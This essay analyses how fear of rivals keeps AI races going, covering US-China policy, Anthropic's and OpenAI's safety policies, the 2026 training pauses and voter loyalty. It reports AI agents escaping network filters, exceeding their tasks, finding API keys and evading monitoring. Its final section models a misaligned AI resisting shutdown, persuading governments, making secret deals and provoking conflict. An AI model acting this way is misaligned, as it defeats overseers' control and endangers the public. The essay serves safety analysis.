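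Chinese official documents show a fear of exclusion more clearly than a fear of American superintelligence. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including advanced chips. The government fears depending on a rival, and its remedy is to build its own technology.

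China's government has also acknowledged the danger of losing control. The 2023 initiative calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024, a national standards committee published a safety framework that includes the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, complained in Paris in early 2025 that worsening relations with the United States were hindering cooperation on such risks. Unlike Hegseth's statement, none of these describes the danger as something to accept in order to keep up with a rival. However, governments write such documents partly for foreign readers, and Chinese officials are asked about the trade-off in public less often than American ones.

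In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania finds it odd that China has not tried to slow AI research, since the state readily uses force against much smaller harms and routinely censors games and films. China's leaders may think the danger is remote, value the economic benefits more, or fear falling behind the United States. Only the last of these would put China in the same trap, and the public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

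Chinese commentators distrust American proposals to slow down. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's AI, preserve American hegemony at the frontier and exclude China from global governance. The newspaper often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, so its view may not be the leadership's. But Amodei does propose to keep China behind while the United States slows down, and a Chinese official can reasonably conclude that Amodei is asking China to accept second place permanently.

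American and Chinese suspicions therefore mirror each other. Vance feared that China would use an American pause to overtake the United States, and the Global Times suspects that Americans want a slowdown to keep China behind. Neither suspicion depends on whether AI is dangerous, so evidence of the danger alone is unlikely to remove either.

### What the American public would trade

Ordinary Americans seem more willing than their leaders to accept slower AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, surveyed just over 3,000 adults. 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules.

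The question did not mention China, and it combined AI safety with data security, which people may care about for different reasons. Someone who accepts slower progress might answer differently if it meant China would take the lead. The survey therefore shows that Americans want rules, but it does not show how much they would risk to have them.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Some participants first read that the United States had to invest more to stay ahead of China, some read that an arms race could cause catastrophic accidents, and some read an appeal to common humanity. All then rated two statements. One called for more investment in military AI even if it worsened the arms race, and the other called for cooperation with China even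 if America lost some of its advantage. The message about staying ahead of China made little difference. Only the warning about accidents clearly shifted opinion, towards cooperation.

These answers predate ChatGPT and the worst of the dispute over chips, so the same messages might work differently now. The dispute over data centres provides more recent evidence. In late August 2026, Trump warned that public opposition to them could give China the upper hand, according to the Straits Times. Many opponents have presumably heard that argument before and still don't want a data centre near them.

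## Companies and political parties

Officials who fear China can still choose among several American developers, who also have rivals at home. Two of these developers have put in writing how a rival's behaviour could change the precautions they take, and their statements are the clearest examples of the reasoning behind the trap. But OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their work in 2026 without a binding agreement that their competitors would do the same, which is some evidence against the trap. The evidence on political parties is mostly about how voters treat politicians, and little of it concerns AI.

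### Founding a company out of fear of another

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces more of it, including Altman's suggestion of a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up staff.

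Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as writing that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, wrote that Musk feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the new organization's bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything that might compromise the safety of humanity. Such a promise can reassure founders that their own AI will be safer than a rival's, but it also makes it easier for them to justify joining the race.

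These messages are better evidence of motive than a press release because the writers did not expect the public to read them. But Altman was trying to interest a wealthy backer and may have stressed the argument most likely to persuade him. Both sides in a lawsuit also have reasons to publish some messages and not others.

The founders of two later companies reasoned similarly. According to Transformer, the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023, saying that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but did not think this was realistic. He was justifying competition with OpenAI by much the same argument that Altman had made about Google eight years earlier.

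These founders shared the trap's central premise, that someone less trustworthy would build the technology if they held back, but they were not strictly in the trap because they had no AI of their own to withdraw. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a new competitor usually makes the race more dangerous. A founder who thinks his company will be much more careful than the others may accept that danger, but he cannot know how the others will respond. According to Altman, DeepMind responded to OpenAI by preparing huge counteroffers to its recruits "to try to kill it".

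Companies also differ from the ethnic groups in Padró i Miquel's model because their members can leave. A researcher who distrusts her employer can join a competitor or start one, so a company should find it harder than a ruler to keep its supporters through fear. But people who left OpenAI to build AI elsewhere gave it new rivals, so each company can now point to more competitors as a reason not to slow down.

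### Anthropic's promise to wait while it leads

Until 2026, Anthropic's main safety commitment did not mention rivals. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

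The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

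| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Go ahead once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can | Go ahead if even one of these competitors falls short |
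| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Go ahead in the meantime |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, and Anthropic promises no delay in that situation, where fear of a rival is strongest. In terms of the tolerated-risk formula, the company commits to caution when its replacement cost is low because it is well ahead, or when its competitors are careful enough that it has less to fear from them.

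The first promise is also easier to escape than to trigger. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it lapses as soon as Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so such evidence may be rare. Anthropic also judges its own lead and has a commercial interest in concluding that the lead is gone.

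On 2 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July, keeps the clause about a significant lead and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. These statements contradict the reading that Anthropic will pause only when it is ahead, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on them as it could on a promise.

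Anthropic's policy does make it harder for managers to use rivals as an excuse. Suppose Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because other companies' systems already create much of that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a risk report themselves, but if this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report too. More people can then object, although they may fear the same competitors.

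Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily read the earlier policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even stop. This gave the company an incentive not to admit it, and such an incentive may lead to low estimates of risk. However, Anthropic could have addressed this problem by having outsiders decide when a model crosses a threshold, without making its willingness to wait depend on having a lead.

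### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's policy also allows for the behaviour of rivals, but in a different way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI considers what to do if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

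- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, but it is narrower than some of the criticism might suggest. It applies only after a competitor has acted, so a rumour about the competitor's plans would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to keep its standards above the competitor's. If two developers both followed the clause, they could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because the less protective one could not use the other to justify going lower. But a third company that ignored safety could still lead both to lower their standards to just above its own.

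The first condition is harder to assess. Suppose a competitor has already released a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. A second model with the same ability may add little danger, because the terrorists can already use the first. This argument fails for misaligned AIs, because each system might escape on its own, and a competitor's carelessness does not make another company's system less dangerous. The framework requires safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models, but the clause does not distinguish between them.

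Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. The group could therefore accept a model more readily because similar ones are already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

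These rules may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Both companies reserve the right in their policies to continue because of rivals, but both stopped some work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that its first slowdown followed the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

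The pause was partial and short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used the gap to question an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours.

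OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, without internet access. OpenAI itself decided that the new defences were good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new defences.

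OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company had planned to release it in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorized tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still listed it among the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

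| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models being prepared for deployment | Two weeks in August | Resumed |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Went ahead |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Still on hold on 18 November |

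Anthropic's slowdown was also partial, since it did not stop all training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it reported halting cyber evaluations with outside partners and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Why they could afford to stop

The tolerated-risk formula can explain these decisions, unlike the simplest version of the trap, in which no company can ever slow down unless its competitors do. The formula predicts that a camp will accept very little extra risk when caution barely affects its chance of winning. Suppose a short pause lowers a company's chance of winning from 80% to 78%, and the other numbers are the same as in the original example. The company should then pause if the risk from continuing is above about 4%, compared with 41% when caution would halve its chance.

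The two training pauses fit this explanation. A company that stops for two weeks can hope to make up the time later, especially if its competitors are also dealing with security problems. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, because it lasted at least seven weeks after the news became public, and competitors could release new models and win customers in that time. But OpenAI had already begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so it still had a strong model to offer. These decisions don't show what a company would do if safety required it to stop for a year.

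A comfortable lead could also explain the pauses, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. Its own framework offers a more direct explanation for the August pause, because it requires adequate safeguards for models with Critical capability even during development. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached that level, continuing as before would have risked breaking this rule. OpenAI could not easily have used the marginal-risk clause to continue, because the clause required proof that a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

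Legal and political pressure probably mattered too. OpenAI's agents had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and more break-ins could have led to lawsuits, criminal investigations and stricter laws. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that the September pause came shortly after reports about OpenAI's agents on US government websites. The agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, and on the Department of Education's site they had found developers' API keys, the codes that programs use to access a service. A company that expected officials to intervene might pause voluntarily to keep control over when and how it resumed.

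OpenAI attributes the pauses to its safety standards, and some of its later choices support this. According to Constantin, its new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which it must keep paying after public attention has moved on. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and acknowledges that this slows its releases. But such measures would also help it in court and with regulators, so they don't show whether OpenAI is acting from conviction or self-protection. The agents in the July attack had compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so even a purely selfish company would have had a reason to contain them.

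Competition may do less to discourage a company from taking precautions against accidents that would quickly hurt the company itself. It is likely to have a stronger effect when the harm would come later or fall mainly on other people, or when the company doubts that the danger is real.

### Voters who excuse their own side

Padró i Miquel briefly applies his model to established democracies. He asks how a voter with conservative moral views should punish a conservative candidate who seems to have strayed from them. Withholding her vote makes a liberal win slightly more likely, which she would like even less. He concludes that supporters will put up with some misbehaviour before they punish it.

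Political scientists have since tested whether voters behave this way. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik had about 1,700 Americans choose between pairs of fictional candidates, whose party, policy positions and personal background varied at random. Some candidates also endorsed an undemocratic measure, such as ignoring rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party.

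Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. In contests that resembled real elections, where candidates' policies usually match their party, they lost only about 3.5%. About 13% of respondents punished an undemocratic candidate from their own party when that meant voting for the other party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies were much more likely to punish undemocratic behaviour, which fits the idea that a smaller fear gap makes leaders easier to hold to account.

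Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 special election in Montana. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Gianforte lost support mainly in politically moderate areas and largely kept it in strongly Republican ones.

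Svolik and three colleagues later ran similar experiments in seven European countries for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023). As in the United States, voters traded democratic principles against other things they wanted. But tolerance of undemocratic behaviour was greater on the right, whereas in the United States it was balanced between the parties.

These results do not show that fear kept voters with their party. A voter may stay because she fears the other party, because she likes her own party's tax policy, or out of habit. She may also see nothing wrong with what her party did. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan found that people tend to regard undemocratic behaviour as democratic when they agree with the politician's policies. Such voters are more like officials who think an AI is safe than officials who accept a known danger because they fear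 a rival. A small punishment at the polls can also have a large effect, since a loss of 3.5% is enough to decide a close election.

### Whether AI has become a partisan cause

A party would be caught in the trap over AI only if its supporters associated a particular system or developer with their own side and expected the other party to benefit if they turned against it. There is clear evidence that politicians treat some AI companies as political opponents, but very little that voters stay loyal to an AI they distrust because they fear the other party's.

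In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity policies as a threat to reliable AI. The order makes a model's political leanings a government concern, but it does not tell agencies to favour any particular developer. It is evidence of hostility towards one kind of AI, though not necessarily of support for another.

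Musk markets Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, as an alternative to politically correct competitors, which might make it the AI most likely to attract such loyalty. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within a week, the Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Partisan loyalty could explain this decision, but the department's wish to have several suppliers explains it at least as well. The department gave contracts of the same maximum value to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Musk had quarrelled publicly with Trump the month before the announcement.

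The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how far a government can go against a developer it dislikes. In early 2026, the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and denounced it as left-wing and "woke". Hegseth moved to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

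The administration was therefore willing to give up one of America's strongest AI systems, despite its warnings about losing to China. It could do so without giving up much of the country's lead because another American supplier was available. The case also differs from the trap because the government objected that Anthropic kept too many limits on its AI, whereas a camp in the trap keeps an AI that has too few. The episode may still make developers more partisan if they conclude that their contracts depend on pleasing the party in power.

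So far, companies have mostly tried to stay on good terms with both parties or with whichever one governs. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Biden's officials had also accepted the advertisement's argument about China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

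Election spending follows a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Both groups back Republicans and Democrats, so each party has funded candidates on both sides of the issue. A voter who wants to punish a candidate for protecting an AI company can therefore sometimes vote for a rival in her own party's primary, without helping the other party.

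Surveys also show less division over AI than party politics might suggest. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. However, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. That gap may largely reflect who was president, since people tend to trust a government run by their own party.

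Such surveys cover AI in general and do not show how people would treat a particular developer. To test that more closely, researchers could adapt Graham and Svolik's method by telling voters that a company had concealed a dangerous failure of its AI, and randomly varying whether the company supported their party and whether restricting it would help a competitor tied to the other party. If voters became more forgiving only when the restriction would help that competitor, this would be evidence of fear of replacement. If they forgave a friendly company in either case, ordinary loyalty would be a better explanation.

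## How a misaligned AI could use or increase the fear

The officials, founders and voters described so far came to fear their rivals without any help from an AI, but a misaligned AI could still benefit from that fear. It might stay in use because its backers are afraid to withdraw it. It might also offer itself to governments that fear a stronger rival, or make rival camps think worse of each other. Setting two governments against each other takes a great deal of ability, while staying in use during other people's quarrels takes hardly any. Evidence that an AI could stay in use this way is therefore little reason to think it could turn governments against each other.

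### Staying in use while others quarrel

In *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American company faces a decision of this kind. It suspects that its best AI is misaligned while China is close behind. In one ending the company shuts the system down, and in the other it carries on. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation in which the company also has two strong American competitors. Both works describe events that the group finds plausible. They can show how the trap might work, but they are not evidence that it would.

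In the later scenario, the company has built Agent-4, an AI that has secretly formed goals of its own. The company's competitors have merged and run a system called Elara-3. After a leaked memo about Agent-4 alarms the public, the president orders each AI to test the other, but human scientists find the results ambiguous. They also conclude that a misaligned system could probably resist retraining, so its developer would have to shut it down and train a new one. American leaders worry that they may lose the race to China if they shut Agent-4 down, but that neither country will win if they carry on with a misaligned AI. The White House decides that it cannot keep running a system that is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

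That standard is lenient, since an official applying it would keep a system with a 40% chance of being misaligned. It happens to be close to the tolerated risks of 41% and 51% calculated earlier from invented numbers. Agent-4 could have stayed in use if the experts had been slightly less sure about its goals.

The decision was also easier because the United States could drop its best system and still have a good one. The companies that merged to run Elara-3 had begun the year only about a month behind. China, which has obtained a copy of Agent-4, stops using it partly because its own AI is by then almost as capable. In *AI 2027*, a single company dominates the American race, and shutting down its system means giving up much more of the country's lead.

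A misaligned AI can benefit from its backers' fear of a rival without having a plan or even knowing about the fear. Vice President Vance's doubts about whether the United States could pause AI development would protect a misaligned American system even if the system did not know about them. This makes it hard to tell whether an AI is counting on the rivalry or merely happens to benefit from it, since it behaves the same way in both cases, at least until somebody tries to withdraw the AI.

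### Offering itself to frightened governments

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project admits to a flaw in the ending of *AI 2027* in which the company shuts Agent-4 down: the AI "just rolls over and dies". In the later scenario, it looks for new backers instead. After the American and Chinese governments stop using it, it approaches the leaders of several dozen other countries with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

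1. The United States did not shut it down because it was dangerous. It did so because Agent-4 refused to be a tool of American dominance.
2. The leaders are right not to trust Agent-4 completely, but they should trust the United States even less, because it wants to turn their countries into permanent client states or dissolve them.
3. Time is short. The United States has far more computing power for AI training than the rest of the world combined and will have superintelligence within a year.
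4. With Agent-4's help, they can keep up for the time being and press the United States to stop.
5. They will be able to see everything Agent-4 does and can switch it off if it ever acts against the national interest.
6. Countries that decline will soon fall behind those that accept.

For leaders open to temptation, it adds that its abilities could also serve their personal and political ambitions.

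The second step appeals purely to fear of replacement. Agent-4 argues that life under American dominance would be worse than the risk of hosting it, without asking anyone to believe that it is safe. In the tolerated-risk formula, it is trying to lower r, the value of living under a rival that keeps control. The promise of an off switch lowers the leaders' estimate of p, the chance that the AI escapes. The warning about other countries makes refusing less attractive, because each leader has to worry about neighbours who might accept.

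Agent-4 also benefits from existing suspicions. Chinese experts, whose own misaligned AI helps them interpret the American tests, come to believe that the United States called Agent-4 misaligned because it would not support American ambitions. China's leaders find this easy to accept because they already think the United States wants to dominate the world. Both AIs then covertly help the story spread to other countries.

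The American government threatens to punish any country that hosts Agent-4. It offers countries that accept inspections access to Elara-3 and a share of the 15% of its AI computing power that it has set aside for them. Its closest allies would also get votes on some major decisions. Those allies and a number of other countries accept. But more than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse to sign, and they start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. The offer would give them a capable alternative but leave them dependent on the United States, which is what they were afraid of. As tensions rise, many of them let Agent-4 run parts of their armed forces.

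Agent-4 and its Chinese partner later make a secret deal with Elara-3 to divide up the resources of outer space, and tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. Over the following decades, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and their leaders realize too late that the AIs have betrayed them.

A sensible government might expect Agent-4 to betray it, because an AI has no lasting tie to its backers and its promise to protect them is worth little once it no longer needs them. But Agent-4 mostly offers control, which does not depend on its loyalty. A government that really can monitor Agent-4 and switch it off can accept its help even while expecting betrayal. The offer looks much worse to a leader who considers whether the switch will still work, and whether anyone will still dare to use it, after a year of relying on Agent-4. A leader who expects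 to be at the mercy of the United States within months may not look that far ahead.

The scenario gives AI a greater ability to persuade and manipulate than *AI 2027* does. Kokotajlo thinks the events unfold a bit too quickly and turn out a bit too well, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen when his group runs exercises in which people act out such crises. How people act in these exercises may depend heavily on who takes part and how the organizers describe the AI.

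### Harming outsiders so that supporters fear revenge

Agent-4 exploits a fear that already exists. Padró i Miquel extends his model of rulers to show how a leader can create such a fear. The leader oppresses the other group, which comes to hate his supporters as well as him. His supporters then have more to fear if that group takes power, so they tolerate more from him.

In the extension, enmity builds up over time. If E is the enmity that group B feels toward group A, o is the amount of oppression that A's leader inflicts, and s is the share of enmity that survives from one period to the next, then

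E(next period) = s × E(this period) + o.

The more B's people hate group A, the more A's members suffer under B's rule, though each further increase in enmity adds less suffering. The leader weighs the money he spends on oppression against the extra tax it lets him collect. He creates more enmity if it fades slowly, if people care more about the future, and if his group is more likely to lose power by ousting him.

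In the first worked example, each leader could take about 1.29 from each of his own supporters. Suppose that violence by A's leader has made B's people so bitter that A's people would lose a further 1 per period under B's rule, and that the bitterness never fades. A's leader can then take about 2.11 from each supporter, minus whatever the violence costs him. B's leader, when in power, can take about 1.75 from each of his own supporters, even though he has oppressed nobody, because they now face a greedier leader on the other side.

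Padró i Miquel's main example is Liberia under Samuel Doe, a member of the Krahn people. Ordinary Krahn received none of the government's spoils, but they helped to defend it because they expected revenge against all Krahn if it fell. The regime was almost exclusively Krahn and had committed atrocities against other groups. He interprets the Rwandan genocide of 1994 partly in the same way. The Rwandan regime made much of the Hutu population take part in killing Tutsi, which ensured that Hutu would dread living under a Tutsi leader.

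A misaligned AI could increase the fear by attacking a rival country in its own country's name. If the rival then wanted revenge on the whole country, people in the AI's country would have more reason to fear a rival victory and would tolerate more risk from their own AI. This would require that the AI could do serious harm without permission and that the victims blamed its country rather than the AI.

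Rivals might not blame a whole camp for an attack by its AI. Unlike the Krahn, who could not change their ethnicity, a camp can switch off its AI, hand over the records and apologize. After the Medicare breach, Australian officials complained to OpenAI, and Americans had no new reason to fear Australia. Blame is more likely to spread between hostile states with secret AI programmes, because the victim cannot tell whether the other government ordered the attack.

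An AI also doesn't have to belong to a group to benefit from divisions. Colonial governments in Africa belonged to none of the groups they ruled. According to Padró i Miquel, they built support for their own presence by protecting some groups and letting them prosper, while demonizing those groups among the rest of the population. In Uganda, the colonial government assigned Nilotic peoples to the army and the Baganda to the civil service. A protected group presumably had reason to worry about what would happen once its protector left. An AI that several camps depend on would be in a position more like a colonial power's than an ethnic leader's.

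### A provocateur that only has to speak

An AI might be able to increase the fear without harming anybody. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a third party that can only send a public message, yet still makes conflict more likely. One example is the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. Pakistan's president had been trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border. After the attack, India mobilized for war and the president moved those troops to the Indian border, which took pressure off the militants. An AI whose backers were thinking of withdrawing it would have a similar reason to want a crisis.

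In the model, the leaders of two countries, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action at the same time. Here, the hawkish action can stand for keeping a distrusted AI and the dovish one for switching it off. A leader gets

- 0 if both are dovish;
- −d for being dovish against a hawk;
- µ − c for being hawkish against a dove; and
- −c if both are hawkish.

The cost c of being hawkish differs between leaders, and each knows only his own. If a leader thinks the other will be hawkish with probability p, he gains µ − c + (d − µ)p by being hawkish rather than dovish. When d is larger than µ, this gain rises with p, so each leader becomes more hawkish if he expects the other to be.

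Suppose µ is 2, d is 8, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A leader with a cost below 2 is always hawkish, and one with a cost above 8 is always dovish. For those in between, the choice depends on what they expect the other leader to do. A leader with a cost of 5 is hawkish only if he thinks the other is more likely than not to be hawkish.

A provocateur now joins the model. He knows A's cost, and everybody knows that he wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. He provokes only when A is wavering, meaning that A would otherwise be dovish but would turn hawkish if he expected B to do so. B understands this, so he concludes from a provocation that A is about to turn hawkish, and he does the same unless his own cost is above 8. A expects that reaction and turns hawkish too. The provocateur's silence also makes B more hawkish, because B can infer that A is not one of the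 waverers, who would have been dovish without a provocateur. With the numbers above, the results are as follows.

| | No provocateur | With a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish | 50% | 68% |
| B is hawkish | 50% | 61% |
| Both are dovish | 25% | 13% |

The provocateur speaks in about 13% of cases, but he nearly halves the chance of peace. Baliga and Sjöström prove that he makes both leaders worse off, whatever their costs.

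The leaders would like to agree to ignore the provocateur, but each wants the other to be dovish whatever his own plans are, so neither can judge the other's intentions from an appeal for calm. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to resolve the hostage crisis in Iran.

To act as a provocateur, an AI would need to know how close its own camp was to withdrawing it, and it would need a way to send a message that both camps noticed. An AI working inside a government or a laboratory might well know how close its camp was. It would have to time its message well, but it would not have to be trusted or even tell a lie. If it didn't know how close its camp was to withdrawing it, the provocation could backfire, because its own camp might remain dovish while the other turned hawkish.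 Provocation is more attractive when tensions are already high.

Provocation also works only in some situations. In a trust dilemma, a provocateur can frighten both sides out of switching off their systems. In a prisoner's dilemma he makes no difference, because both sides keep their systems on anyway. In a game of chicken, where each side would rather back down when the other is aggressive, he cannot manipulate them at all. A second provocateur in the other country does not necessarily make things worse. When the second one stays silent, A learns that B is less likely to be hawkish than A might have feared, which makes A harder to frighten.

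### Provocateurs and peacemakers in an experiment

*Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2025) tested this model with 200 people in Mexico City. In the first half of the experiment, 101 of them played a two-person game like the one described above, while the others played in groups of three. In some groups, the third player was a provocateur who earned more if the first player was hawkish and the second dovish, and in others a peacemaker who earned more if both were dovish. The third player knew the first player's cost and could send only one of two messages, recommending either the hawkish or the dovish action.

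In theory, the provocateurs should have sent the hawkish message in about 11% of rounds, when the first player was wavering. They sent it in about half of rounds, with no clear relation to the first player's cost. Players chose the hawkish action in 36% of cases without a third party and 34% with a provocateur, a difference that was not significant.

Players were more hawkish after a hawkish message and more dovish after a dovish one, even though the messages contained no information about the other player's costs. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages drew both players' attention to the same action, so each expected the other to choose it. If so, an AI could influence two rivals with less skill than Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur needs, because it would only have to send a message that both hear.

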